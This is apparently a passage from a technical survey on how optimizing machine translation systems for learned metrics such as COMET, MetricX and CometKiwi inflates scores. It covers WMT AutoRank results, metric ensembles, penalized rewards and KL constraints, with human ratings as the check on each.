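Lexical metrics have no trained parameters to share with COMET, but they can be biased in the opposite direction, because they penalize freer wording even when the translation is just as good. Pombal and colleagues raise this possibility, and their results for individual languages support it. Against strong competitors, COMET's accuracy was 0.996 and chrF's was 0.019 from English into Czech, while COMET's was 0.218 and chrF's was 0.788 from Japanese into Chinese. The two metrics gave almost opposite rankings with high confidence, and which one was right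 depended on whether raters liked Tower's output in that language.

Tan and colleagues found failures of both kinds when they reranked with CometKiwi. In English–Japanese translation, annotators rated the 7-billion-parameter model with reranking above the 14-billion-parameter model without it. But no small model overtook a larger one on BLEU or chrF++ when scores were averaged over high-resource languages.

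In English–Icelandic translation, BLEU and chrF++ fell for every model except the largest, while the scores from all the held-out learned metrics rose steadily as the number of candidates increased. The lexical metrics were right, because the learned metrics failed to penalize text with Chinese words mixed in, even though they came from several families and all had access to the Icelandic reference.

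That result also shows the limits of using several learned metrics at once. If $k$ metrics are equally reliable and each pair of them has an error correlation of $c$, averaging them reduces random error only as much as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,c}$$

independent metrics would. With five metrics and a $c$ of 0.5, that is 1.7. Adding an unlimited number of similar metrics would never get beyond 2.

Learned and lexical metrics are more informative together because they are likely biased in opposite directions. If both improve, as they did with CometKiwi-filtered data, the gain is probably real. If learned metrics rise and lexical ones fall, someone has to read the translations to find out why.

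### What papers report

*Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024) surveyed 345 translation papers from the ACL and EMNLP conferences between 2020 and 2023. Fewer than a quarter reported any neural metric, so most could not have used a second, learned metric to check their results.

Human evaluation remains uncommon. *Pearmut* (2026) classified 108 translation papers from three major conferences in 2025 and found human evaluation unnecessary in 27. Only 26 of the other 81, about a third, included it. Even in those 26, the protocol was often improvised or not described.

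*Feedback as an Interface* (2026), a study of how LLMs revise translations, bases most of its findings on xCOMET and acknowledges that this is only one metric family. It repeats one comparison with MetricX-24 and describes the agreement as additional automatic evidence, which is suitably modest because both metrics are learned.

In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) trained NLLB with GRPO, using as the reward the average of CometKiwi and LaBSE, a model that compares the meaning of the source and the translation. They describe a 2022 version of COMET as fully independent validation with no overlap with the reward family. This is hard to accept, since CometKiwi is built on the COMET framework, and Pombal and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.56 between the two metrics.

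In Garcia-Estrada and colleagues' Japanese results, three epochs of supervised fine-tuning raised chrF++ by 1.46 points and COMET by 0.006, while GRPO raised them by 0.86 and 0.018. They suggest that GRPO found translations closer in meaning, but COMET may simply share some of CometKiwi's biases. GRPO also did better on BERTScore, which gives their interpretation some support. Their best automatic evidence is that chrF++ rose in all 13 languages, by up to 5 points. In their small preference study in four languages, people noticed the large gains but not the small ones.

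Other researchers evaluate with LLM judges that were not used in training. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) used a purpose-built judge, CuRIL, as the reward for training a Qwen3 model to translate social media posts. Two judges from other developers, GLM-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then scored the trained model above both the original model and a fine-tuned one. A standard learned metric would have been a poor alternative, because CometKiwi's correlation with human judgments on such translations was only 0.21. But the results for Prometheus 2 and InstructScore are a reason to be cautious when judges agree.

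Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) lets readers directly compare held-out metric results with human results. The team fine-tuned Gemma 3 on translations that included the best of 128 samples according to MetricX-24-QE. They then applied reinforcement learning with several rewards, including MetricX-24-QE and chrF. They evaluated the model with MetricX-24 and COMET, and noted that they hadn't explicitly optimized for COMET.

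On both metrics, the 12-billion-parameter TranslateGemma beat the original 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on average over 55 language pairs. The MetricX error score was 3.60 versus 4.04, and the COMET score was 83.5 versus 83.1. Professional translators also rated the systems under MQM, where lower is better:

| Direction | Gemma 3 27B | TranslateGemma 12B | TranslateGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Serbian | 10.4 | 15.8 | 8.7 |
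| English–Marathi | 4.7 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| English–Chinese | 7.4 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| English–Swahili | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 6.3 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| English–Korean | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| English–Italian | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| English–German | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Czech–German | 10.2 | 11.4 | 10.3 |
| Japanese–English | 11.6 | 15.7 | 13.4 |

Human raters scored the smaller TranslateGemma below Gemma 3 in seven of the ten directions and above it in only two, which doesn't support the ranking that both metrics gave. The human evaluation used different texts and far fewer languages, which may explain some of the discrepancy. The model's advantage on COMET was also small, at 0.4 points, which corresponds to between 70% and 75% agreement in Kocmi and colleagues' table.

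The comparison between the two 27-billion-parameter models is more favorable to TranslateGemma, which was clearly better in seven directions, about equal in the two into German, and 1.8 points worse from Japanese into English. The team traced the loss to mistranslated names, an error that COMET is known to penalize too little. Overall, the translators' ratings confirmed that the whole training procedure helped, but they can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of fine-tuning.

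## Metric-optimized systems in the WMT shared tasks

TranslateGemma's developers chose their own test texts, metrics and competitors, whereas at WMT outside organizers choose them and every team translates the same documents.

WMT's main competition is the general translation task. Teams have about two weeks to translate unseen texts, and the organizers add translations from online services and large language models. Scores from human raters determine the official ranking. A second competition, the metrics task, has run since 2008. Metrics score translations from the general task, and the organizers rank the metrics by their agreement with human raters.

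### The automatic ranking

In 2024 and 2025, the WMT organizers published an automatic ranking called AutoRank before they had finished collecting human ratings. *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2024) describes the first AutoRank, which averaged two metrics, MetricX-23-XL, which uses a reference, and CometKiwi-DA-XL, which doesn't. The organizers wanted metrics with different weaknesses. A poor reference doesn't affect CometKiwi's scores, and MetricX can use the reference to penalize output in the wrong language.

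AutoRank converts each metric to a scale from 1 for the best system to $N$, the number of systems, for the worst. If $x_m$ is a system's score on metric $m$, and $b_m$ and $w_m$ are the best and worst scores of any system, then

$$\text{AutoRank} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{m}\left(1+(N-1)\,\frac{b_m-x_m}{b_m-w_m}\right)$$

The worst system sets the far end of the scale, so a few very poor entries push the scores of the good ones close together. For English to German, the scale ran to 27, and 15 systems scored between 1.0 and 3.0.

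The organizers also used AutoRank to help choose which systems people would rate. In 2024, they excluded closed systems outside the top third and open systems outside the top two thirds, and AutoRank became the official result for the excluded systems. A team could therefore gain from a high metric score even though human ratings determined the main ranking.

The rules allowed teams to optimize a metric. Even teams in the constrained track, which limited training data and pretrained models, could use any public metric from earlier metrics tasks, including COMET and BLEURT. Kocmi and colleagues warned that systems that had used COMET or MetricX, for example in MBR decoding, would get artificially high scores.

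### Tower's lead in 2024

Unbabel, the company that develops COMET, entered a 70-billion-parameter model called Tower-v2 and chose its translations by MBR decoding with COMET. The system ranked first, with the best score on both AutoRank metrics, in eight directions: from English into Czech, German, Spanish, Hindi, Icelandic, Japanese and Russian, and from Czech into Ukrainian. Unbabel used neither metric for decoding, but CometKiwi is closely related to COMET. Pombal and colleagues later tested MintAdjust on Unbabel's system.

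Professional ratings are available for some of the same translations. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, report on that year's metrics task, for which they collected MQM ratings of the leading systems in three language pairs. The table compares some of them (lower is better in every column):

| System | English–German, AutoRank | English–German, MQM | English–Spanish, AutoRank | English–Spanish, MQM |
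|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower-v2 | 1.0 | 1.65 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 | 1.8 | 1.58 | 1.9 | 0.12 |
| Dubformer | 1.8 | 1.58 | 2.0 | 0.43 |
| Claude 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.28 | 2.1 | 0.26 |
| Mistral Large | 2.0 | 1.93 | 2.2 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.2 | 2.20 | 2.4 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.5 | 3.62 | 2.6 | 0.52 |

Tower came third in German and second in Spanish. From Japanese into Chinese, it was fourth among the machine systems, with an error score of 1.69 compared with 1.22 for Claude 3.5. AutoRank correctly placed Tower among the best systems but greatly exaggerated its lead. In German, Tower's AutoRank lead over GPT-4 was slightly larger than GPT-4's lead over Llama 3. The raters found Tower and GPT-4 nearly equal, while Llama 3 had more than twice the error score of either.

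Tower's human rank also depended on the type of text. On social media posts it came second in German and first in Spanish, but on news it came 11th of 17 systems in German and 7th of 14 in Spanish. Social media posts made up more than half of the rated German segments, which helped its overall score. MBR decoding with MetricX also did worst on English–German news in the study by Kovacs and colleagues. The similarity could be a coincidence, since only 90 German news segments were rated, each by one person.

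The human ratings also have weaknesses. In both of these language pairs, raters judged translations of speech against an error-prone automatic transcript. This put Dubformer at a disadvantage because it worked from the audio. Unbabel also supplied the raters for Spanish, though they were professionals who followed a fixed protocol.

### Systems that one metric favors

When related metrics rate a system much higher than other metrics do, its developers may have tuned it to one of them. In the 2024 English–Czech results, CUNI-GA, a system from Charles University, had the second-best CometKiwi score, 0.726, but only tied for 13th on MetricX, with an error score of 3.7. IKUN had the same MetricX score but only 0.638 on CometKiwi. CUNI-GA's name suggests that the team used the genetic algorithm that Jon and Bojar had developed to search for high-scoring translations.

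AutoRank converted CUNI-GA's scores to 1.2 for CometKiwi and 3.4 for MetricX. Their average of 2.3 put the system fourth, ahead of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Averaging the two metrics reduced the benefit of an extreme score on one of them, but the benefit was still large.

The effect of reranking isn't always so obvious. *Cogs in a Machine, Doing What They're Meant to Do* (2024) describes AMI, an English–Icelandic system that used a 2022 version of CometKiwi to choose among 20 translations, five from each of four models using beam search. In AutoRank, AMI scored 0.663 on the larger CometKiwi, slightly above the 0.657 for IKUN-C, which had the same MetricX score of 4.9. A small pool of beam search outputs probably left little room to exploit the metric.

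### Why the metrics task can miss the problem

Freitag and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned neural metrics remain strong on translations by large language models. MetricX-24 and xCOMET were among the winners, with average agreement scores of 0.721 and 0.719, compared with 0.589 for BLEU. This conclusion covers the translation systems as a group, and none of the report's main findings deals separately with metric-optimized ones.

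A metric can do very well in such a test while ranking the optimized system too high. The 17 machine systems in the English–German evaluation form 136 pairs. A metric that wrongly ranked Tower first but ordered the other systems correctly would misorder only two pairs, Tower against GPT-4 and Tower against Dubformer, and its pairwise accuracy would still be 98.5%. The organizers used a softer measure that also accounts for statistical confidence, but a single system still has little influence on an average over so many pairs.

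CometKiwi did worse, with an average of 0.640. The metric sentinel-cand-mqm scored 0.650, although it takes only the candidate translation as input and so can't measure whether a fluent sentence has the right meaning. CometKiwi also takes the source as input, but that gave it no advantage in this test. This is worrying because developers often use CometKiwi for reranking and as a reward.

### Trained metrics against LLM judges in 2025

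The 2025 task attracted 36 teams and covered 32 language pairs, half of them with human evaluation. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a new AutoRank with five components. Three were learned metrics: MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL, xCOMET-XL and CometKiwi-XL. The other two came from GEMBA-ESA, a prompt that asks a language model to judge a translation without a reference, with GPT-4.1 and Command A as the judges. For language pairs without a human reference, the organizers left out CometKiwi. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, they used only chrF++ because nobody had shown the other metrics to be reliable for those languages.

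The organizers also changed the scaling to limit the influence of very weak systems. With every metric oriented so that higher is better, a system's score $x_m$ becomes

$$z_m = \frac{x_m-\mathrm{median}_m}{\max(\varepsilon,\; Q_{100}-Q_{25})}$$

where $Q_{100}$ is the best score on that metric, $Q_{25}$ is the 25th percentile and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. AutoRank averages the $z_m$ with equal weights and maps the result onto the range from 1 to $N$. The best system on a metric can't get a $z_m$ above 1, however far ahead it is, so no single metric can produce an unlimited lead. But a system that leads on three related metrics still benefits three times.

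The English–Egyptian Arabic results show how much the two kinds of metric disagreed. The organizers reversed the sign of MetricX, so higher is better in every column except AutoRank:

| System | AutoRank | CometKiwi | MetricX | xCOMET | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 0.658 | −5.7 | 0.388 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
| Wenyiil | 2.5 | 0.650 | −6.4 | 0.337 | 73.3 | 79.2 |
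| CommandA-WMT | 4.0 | 0.621 | −7.0 | 0.311 | 75.4 | 77.8 |
| Yolu | 5.4 | 0.658 | −6.6 | 0.323 | 63.9 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6 | 0.552 | −7.6 | 0.267 | 84.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.5 | 0.534 | −7.8 | 0.265 | 84.1 | 78.4 |
| Command A | 8.3 | 0.533 | −8.5 | 0.238 | 80.0 | 75.8 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, ranked first on MetricX and xCOMET and tied for first on CometKiwi, but both judges ranked it seventh. Yolu shared the top CometKiwi score, but GPT-4.1 ranked it 21st. GPT-4.1 ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first, but that system came eighth on AutoRank because the three learned metrics outweighed the two judges.

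Optimization for learned metrics would produce this pattern, but so could a disagreement about dialect. The judges' prompt names the target language, whereas CometKiwi receives no indication that the translation should be in Egyptian rather than standard Arabic. In English–Czech translation, where dialect isn't an issue, both judges ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT third, largely agreeing with the learned metrics that it was one of the best systems. The judges and metrics agreed much less about Laniqo, which had the second-best xCOMET score in Czech but was ranked below more than two dozen other systems by the GPT-4.1 judge.

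In the Bhojpuri ranking, which used only chrF++, Shy-hunyuan-MT came 21st of 35 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first. The change of metric may not fully explain Shy-hunyuan-MT's rank, because small models may know less Bhojpuri. Wenyiil, with 14 billion parameters, came second in both Arabic and Bhojpuri.

Kocmi and colleagues added GEMBA-ESA partly to reduce the bias toward systems that use reranking, but found that some participants, whom they don't name, had used it as a reward model. They also acknowledge that learned metrics correlate highly with one another. Announcing a metric, or choosing one that has won a recent metrics task, makes it easy for teams to guess what to optimize. Because the teams want to rank highly, this creates the conditions for what Manheim and Garrabrant call an adversarial Goodhart effect.

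Because of these problems, the organizers said that human ratings would replace the preliminary ranking. For human evaluation, they first selected the eight constrained systems with the best automatic scores, then added the best remaining systems, usually for a total of 18 per language pair. Professional annotators rated them under ESA, or under MQM for two language pairs (Kocmi, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). WMT (2026) called Hunyuan the top constrained system of 2025 and recommended it as a starting point for new entrants. The system that led the automatic ranking therefore seems to have been strong, as Tower was in 2024.

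### What a ranking can't isolate

Even a perfect human ranking wouldn't isolate the effect of optimizing a metric, because Tower differed from GPT-4 in training data, size and design as well as decoding method. If Tower's base model was better at Czech than at Chinese, its rank would vary between the two languages even if optimizing COMET had no effect. To separate these causes, a team would have to enter the same model twice, once with greedy decoding and once with MBR decoding, as controlled human studies do when they compare decoding methods.

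The 2025 task included a nearly matched pair of systems, Command A and CommandA-WMT. Both have 111 billion parameters, and the second is presumably the first after tuning for the competition. From English into Czech, CommandA-WMT scored higher on all five metrics. Into Egyptian Arabic, it scored higher on the three learned metrics and with Command A as the judge, but with GPT-4.1 as the judge it scored 75.4, compared with 80.0 for Command A. Into Bhojpuri, its chrF++ score was 31.8, compared with 34.4 for Command A. These results suggest that the tuning helped in Czech, but they don't show whether the tuning used a metric or whether ordinary training on translations made the difference.

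The organizers' choices also affect the comparison. They gave all the general-purpose models the same simple prompt, which may have put some translation models at a disadvantage. They also scored each paragraph without its document, so AutoRank did not penalize inconsistencies between paragraphs that a system had translated in isolation.

### Human ratings for every system in 2026

Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would evaluate every system, with "no downsampling using automatic metrics". WMT's rules allow exceptions for obviously broken systems and, if there are too many entries, for the worst unconstrained ones. To make human evaluation affordable, the organizers planned to choose dynamically which translations to rate. They also decided not to publish preliminary automatic results.

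Participants must fill in a questionnaire about their model and submit a paper describing how they built it, but the rules don't specifically require them to disclose which metrics they used in training or decoding. Requiring this would take little effort and would make it much easier to study these systems as a group.

The new rules remove the direct advantage of a high metric score, but teams still need to choose among their own translations. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that compares candidates in a round-robin vote. The paper reports a much higher correlation with human judgments than standard quality-aware decoding achieves. That correlation could weaken among the translations the vote selects, so the human ratings will be a better test. The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page includes the general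 task's findings, which the organizers are due to present in Budapest in November 2026.

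## Combining metrics and constraining the optimizer

WMT's organizers averaged several metrics in AutoRank so that no single one would decide the ranking. Developers can do the same during optimization by maximizing a combination of metrics. They can also add rules that catch known failures, or limit how far training moves the model from its starting point. None of these requires changing the metrics.

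### When an ensemble helps

Combining metrics into an ensemble helps if the metrics make mistakes on different outputs. In the earlier example of a seller who hadn't shipped an order yet, MBR decoding with MetricX chose a translation that wrongly said the item was out of stock. The table compares that translation with three others from Kovacs and colleagues. The numbers in parentheses rank the four translations on each metric, from 0 (best) to 3 (worst).

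| Translation | MetricX error | CometKiwi | COMET | Average rank | Rater's error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "don't have it in stock yet" | 0.259 (0) | 0.70 (3) | 0.68 (3) | 2.00 | 11 |
| "it was not ready yet" | 0.264 (1) | 0.87 (0) | 0.73 (2) | 1.00 | 0 |
| "not yet, and it will be shipped" | 0.659 (2) | 0.83 (2) | 0.74 (1) | 1.67 | 1 |
| "not yet, it will be sent" | 0.981 (3) | 0.86 (1) | 0.76 (0) | 1.33 | 1 |

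MetricX alone picks the worst translation, but the average rank picks the one in which the rater found no errors. Now replace CometKiwi with xCOMET-XXL, which also put the "in stock" version first. That version then has ranks of 0, 0 and 3, and its average of 1.00 beats all the others. The ensemble still has three members, but two of them share the mistake. (These scores come from a comparison with a human reference, which a real decoder wouldn't have.)

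The best-of-$n$ model gives a rough idea of how much shared errors matter. If $k$ metrics each correlate with quality at $r$, and their errors correlate with one another at $c$, the average of their scores correlates with quality at

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1-r^2)\,\dfrac{1+(k-1)\,c}{k}}}$$

With $r = 0.3$, three metrics combined reach a correlation of 0.48 if their errors are independent, but only 0.36 if their errors correlate at $c = 0.5$. Suppose again that there are 128 candidates and that greedy output is one standard deviation better than the pool average. The gain in human score over greedy decoding is then −0.2 with one metric, +0.2 with three metrics whose errors are independent, and −0.1 with three whose errors correlate at 0.5.

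### Combining ranks

Metrics use different scales, so Kovacs and colleagues combined ranks rather than scores. Each metric ranks the 128 candidates for a sentence from 0 to 127. The system then keeps the candidate whose average, median, 75th-percentile or worst rank is best.

Using ranks limits the damage from a gross overestimate, because a candidate can't do better than first place on a metric however high it scores. The drawback is that a severe error that only one metric detects also lowers the candidate by at most 127 places on that metric.

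The rules differ in how they treat a metric that disagrees with the rest. Under the median, a minority of metrics can't get a bad candidate selected, but they also can't prevent its selection when they correctly detect an error. Choosing by worst rank lets any single metric block a candidate. This helps when the other metrics miss an error, but it also lets a metric block a good translation that it wrongly scores low. In the table, the rater deducted only one point from "not yet, it will be sent", but its worst rank is 3, the same as that of the "in stock" version.

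Kovacs and colleagues also tried two-step ensembles, which used one or more QE metrics to filter the candidates down to between 4 and 64, then one or more metrics in the MBR step. A single-step ensemble takes more compute because it runs every reference-based metric on all pairs of candidates.

### What raters found

Raters judged five ensembles, of which three were average-rank and two were two-step. The best was an average-rank ensemble of metrics whose licences permit commercial use. It significantly outperformed greedy decoding over the six language pairs combined (p < 0.001) and had the best human score in every pair except English–Hindi. Raters judged only four of these ensembles in all six pairs, so a result this strong is unlikely to be a chance product of trying many combinations.

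For German and Chinese, this ensemble had nine members. Five were MetricX, MetricX-QE, COMET, BLEURT and YiSi. The other four were the lexical metrics sentence-level BLEU, chrF, chrF++ and TER, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference. The licence restriction excluded xCOMET and CometKiwi, so COMET was the only metric from its family. A larger ensemble without the restriction had 14 members, six from the COMET family.

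The next table gives the MQM error scores by type of text, where lower is better. "No lexical" is the nine-metric ensemble without its four lexical members. "MetricX pair" filters with MetricX-QE and then applies MBR decoding with MetricX.

| Text | Greedy | Nine metrics | No lexical | 14 metrics | MetricX pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German news | 1.95 | 2.16 | 1.91 | 1.99 | 2.05 |
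| English–German user reviews | 3.66 | 2.81 | 3.12 | 3.71 | 3.09 |
| English–German Mastodon posts | 1.29 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.19 | 1.65 |
| English–German speech | 3.59 | 2.88 | 2.65 | 2.97 | 2.61 |
| Chinese–English news | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.15 | 2.98 | 3.83 |
| Chinese–English user reviews | 2.28 | 2.06 | 2.42 | 2.22 | 2.39 |
| Chinese–English manuals | 1.70 | 1.58 | 1.55 | 2.35 | 2.76 |

The MetricX pair did worse than greedy decoding on five of the seven types of text, as one would expect if the two metrics share errors. The 14-metric ensemble did worse than the nine-metric one, also on five types. Averaging ranks weights every metric equally, so adding five more metrics from the COMET family may have given that family's errors too much weight.

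It is less clear whether the lexical metrics helped. The ensemble without them had the lower error score on five types of text, though two of those differences are negligible. The full nine-metric ensemble did better over whole language pairs. Lexical metrics measure quality poorly, but their errors differ from those of the learned metrics. The breakdown by text type has too few segments to show whether their poor accuracy or their different errors matter more.

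The ensemble also largely avoided the loss of accuracy that MetricX caused. On German speech, the accuracy part of the error score was 1.77 with greedy decoding, 2.44 with MetricX and 1.56 with the nine-metric ensemble. On Chinese manuals it was 1.38, 2.19 and 0.96. Kovacs and colleagues attribute the improvement to the metrics' different biases. Their results fit that explanation, but they tested only one translation model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and raters didn't judge translations chosen by the median or worst-rank rules.

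### Combining metrics in a reward

An ensemble can also serve as a training reward. In the English–German run, training on BLEURT alone had produced the same hotel review for hundreds of sources. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* repeated the run with BLEURT plus BERTScore and with BLEURT plus COMET. Both combinations raised the entropy of the output from 6.58 bits to 11.55, the same as for the human references, so the repeated sentences had disappeared.

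The researchers had expected word-level information to prevent the collapse. BERTScore supplies it by matching individual words, but COMET, which computes one vector for each text, worked just as well on this measure. A simpler explanation is that the second metric only has to give the hotel review a low score. COMET does, since its score turned strongly negative in the run that trained on BLEURT alone.

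When the reward combined BLEURT and COMET, scores from COMET and both versions of UniTE rose by about 14.5%, while scores from metrics not trained on human ratings held steady. The rise is weak evidence of better translation, because COMET was part of the reward and UniTE uses the same language model as COMET.

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues averaged LaBSE with CometKiwi so that LaBSE would penalize fluent translations that aren't faithful to the source. On 5,060 translations into four languages, the two scores correlated at only 0.53, so each could offset some of the other's errors.

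The team first tested the rewards on sets of six candidates that ranged from a human translation to nonsense. For Tibetan, CometKiwi's scores were almost unrelated to the true order (an absolute correlation of 0.12), but LaBSE's correlation was 0.89 and the average's was 0.87. For Yoruba, LaBSE alone reached 0.94 and the average 0.93, so adding a less reliable metric lowered the correlation slightly. These candidates were artificially degraded translations, which are probably easier to order than a model's own samples.

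Averaging LaBSE and CometKiwi, however, offers little protection against output in the wrong language, because neither metric takes the target language as an input. LaBSE gives texts in different languages similar vectors if they mean the same thing, and it gives an exact copy of the source a perfect similarity score.

### Penalizing known failures

A developer who knows how a model exploits a metric can check for it directly. Zhiwei He and colleagues turned their checks on language and length into a penalty, which they subtracted from the QE reward. The penalty has to be larger than the metric's scoring error. In their whisky example, COMET-QE-DA scored a German translation 1.74 points above the correct English one, so a penalty of 1 would have left the German version ahead.

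Liu and colleagues developed a more elaborate reward called WALAR to fix the failures they had found with MetricX. For a source $x$ and a translation $y$, it is

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language} \\ \mathrm{MetricX}(x,y) + 20\,F_1(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

MetricX's error score is negated here, so it runs from −25 (worst) to 0. A translation in the wrong language gets −25 and no credit for matching words.

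The second term measures how completely the words of the two texts correspond. A multilingual model, BGE-M3, computes a vector for each word in context, and the method pairs a source word with a translated word if each is sufficiently similar to the other. Let $W$ be the number of pairs, $m$ the number of words in the source and $n$ the number in the translation. Precision is $W/n$ and recall is $W/m$, so

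$$F_1 = \frac{2W}{m+n}$$

Suppose a source has 10 words and the translation renders each with one word but adds four invented ones. $F_1$ is then 20/24, or 0.83, and the reward is 3.3 points lower than it would be without the additions. Omissions lower the reward in the same way.

The word score also has weaknesses. A word copied from the source matches itself very well, so this term alone would encourage translations that mix languages. Liu and colleagues therefore use a second language detector to find and mask such passages before computing the score. The formula also counts pairs rather than distinct words, so if a model wrote its translation twice, each source word could pair with both copies, and $F_1$ could exceed 1. The trained model's output was about as long as the references, so the model doesn't seem to have exploited this.

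The team trained LLaMAX with parts of the reward to see what each contributed. The scores in this table are for translation out of the main test languages, and xCOMET here assigns its minimum score to output in the wrong language:

| Reward | Wrong language | Average tokens | Multilingual BLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original LLaMAX) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
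| MetricX + language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| Full WALAR | 4.4% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |
| Human reference | 0% | 62 | – | – |

The language check fixed the most obvious failure but left BLEU below the original model's. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower BLEU to translations that added material. xCOMET scored that run highest, so a developer who relied on xCOMET would have left out the word score.

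Choosing a weight of 20 also meant favoring BLEU over xCOMET. On validation data, raising the weight from 0 to 5 increased BLEU from 12.9 to 18.3 and slightly increased xCOMET. Going from 5 to 20 added 1.4 BLEU but lowered xCOMET by 1.5, and at 25 both scores were clearly worse. The team trusted BLEU more because training optimized a learned metric, which is reasonable, but it didn't use human ratings to decide.

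### Keeping the model close to ordinary translation

Rules catch only failures that someone has anticipated. A more general approach is to leave the reward as it is and limit how much training can change the model.

*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* did this by mixing the ordinary likelihood loss into minimum risk training:

$$L = \lambda\, L_{\text{risk}} + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{likelihood}}$$

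A model that outputs a hotel review for every source gives the human translations very low probabilities, so its likelihood loss is high whatever score BLEURT gives it. The best results were at $\lambda$ = 0.4 or 0.6, where the learned metrics rose and the others held steady. The method needs human translations, so a team like Liu's that trains on untranslated text can't use it.

The KL penalty in GRPO needs no translations because it compares the model only with its own starting point, $p_0$. If $\beta$ is the penalty's weight and training could reach the exact optimum of reward minus penalty, each output would end up with a probability proportional to

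$$p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose worthless outputs start with a combined probability of 1 in 1,000 and earn one point more than all other translations. They make up most of the optimal policy's output if $\beta$ is below about 0.14. If they start at 8%, as wrong-language output roughly did in LLaMAX, $\beta$ has to stay above about 0.4 to prevent this. The penalty is therefore better at preventing text the model rarely produced to begin with than failures it is already prone to.

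The penalty also holds back improvements. It depends only on how probable the text was originally, so it treats an excellent translation the same as the worthless output if both start out equally rare and earn the same extra point.

The run that trained LLaMAX on MetricX alone used a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.01$, but 92% of its output still ended up in the wrong language. If every sentence had started with the average 7.7% chance of this failure, raising that chance to 92% would have added about 2.1 to the KL divergence. At $\beta = 0.01$, the added penalty would be about 0.02, much smaller than GRPO's normalized advantages, which are typically around 1 in size.

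Garcia-Estrada and colleagues tried four values of $\beta$ and found almost no effect on their best chrF++ scores:

| Target language | $\beta = 0$ | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 51.14 | 51.03 | 51.23 | 51.14 |
| Traditional Chinese | 19.20 | 18.59 | 18.97 | 18.77 |

They suggest that their training method, LoRA, already restricted the model enough, since it freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. At these values, the penalty didn't clearly help or hurt. Because the table compares the best checkpoint (saved version of the model) from each run, it can't show whether a stronger penalty would have prevented a later collapse.

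### Stopping early

Choosing the best checkpoint is one remedy. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues' Tibetan models, trained with a 10,000-step schedule, eventually fell from above 20 chrF++ to below 2, but the smaller model's best checkpoint had gained 2.47 points. The team attributes the collapse to GRPO's normalization, which turned tiny reward differences into large updates once the 12 sampled translations of a sentence had nearly identical rewards.

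Early stopping works only if the developer monitors something other than the reward. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, the English–German checkpoint with the highest BLEURT score wrote hotel reviews instead of translating. Monitoring chrF++ instead requires some human reference translations, even if training uses none.

Stopping early also gives up any real improvement that later training would have brought. When the researchers stopped the BLEURT run before its collapse, the model had gained more on BLEURT, COMET and UniTE than the model trained with the mixed likelihood loss, but its BLEU and BERTScore had fallen. Without human ratings, it isn't clear which model translated better.

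A developer can also limit training to a single round of selection. Liu and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence, kept the one with the highest WALAR reward and fine-tuned LLaMAX on the results. This raised average BLEU from 17.3 to 18.8 and xCOMET from 65.0 to 67.3, while full reinforcement learning raised them to 19.5 and 71.3. The simpler method achieved about 70% of the BLEU gain but just over a third of the xCOMET gain. Some of the extra xCOMET gain from reinforcement learning may therefore come from errors that xCOMET shares with MetricX.

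### Human evidence for the training remedies

He and colleagues report that human preference studies confirmed the gains from their penalized reward. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* includes no human evaluation of its combined metrics or mixed loss. For the other two rewards, bilingual or native speakers compared translations from the trained and original models without knowing which was which:

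| Reward | Direction | Trained model better | Original better | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALAR | Azerbaijani–Portuguese | 42% | 24% | 34% |
| WALAR | English–Kannada | 51% | 10% | 39% |
| LaBSE + CometKiwi | English–Traditional Chinese | 68% | 8% | 24% |
| LaBSE + CometKiwi | English–Bengali | 20% | 31% | 49% |
| LaBSE + CometKiwi | English–Turkish | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| LaBSE + CometKiwi | English–Polish | 35% | 41% | 24% |

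People preferred the WALAR-trained model in both directions, though these are only two of the 1,414 that Liu and colleagues evaluated automatically. The average rating from Gemini 3 Flash, which was not used in training, also rose from 57 to 67 out of 100 across the directions it judged.

For the mix of LaBSE and CometKiwi, the preference is statistically significant only in Traditional Chinese. The original NLLB often confuses traditional and simplified characters, so part of that gain may come from correcting an unusual defect. One annotator judged about 50 sentences per language, which is too few to rule out small gains in the other three. In Bengali, chrF++ rose by almost 2 points, but the annotator chose the original model's translation more often.

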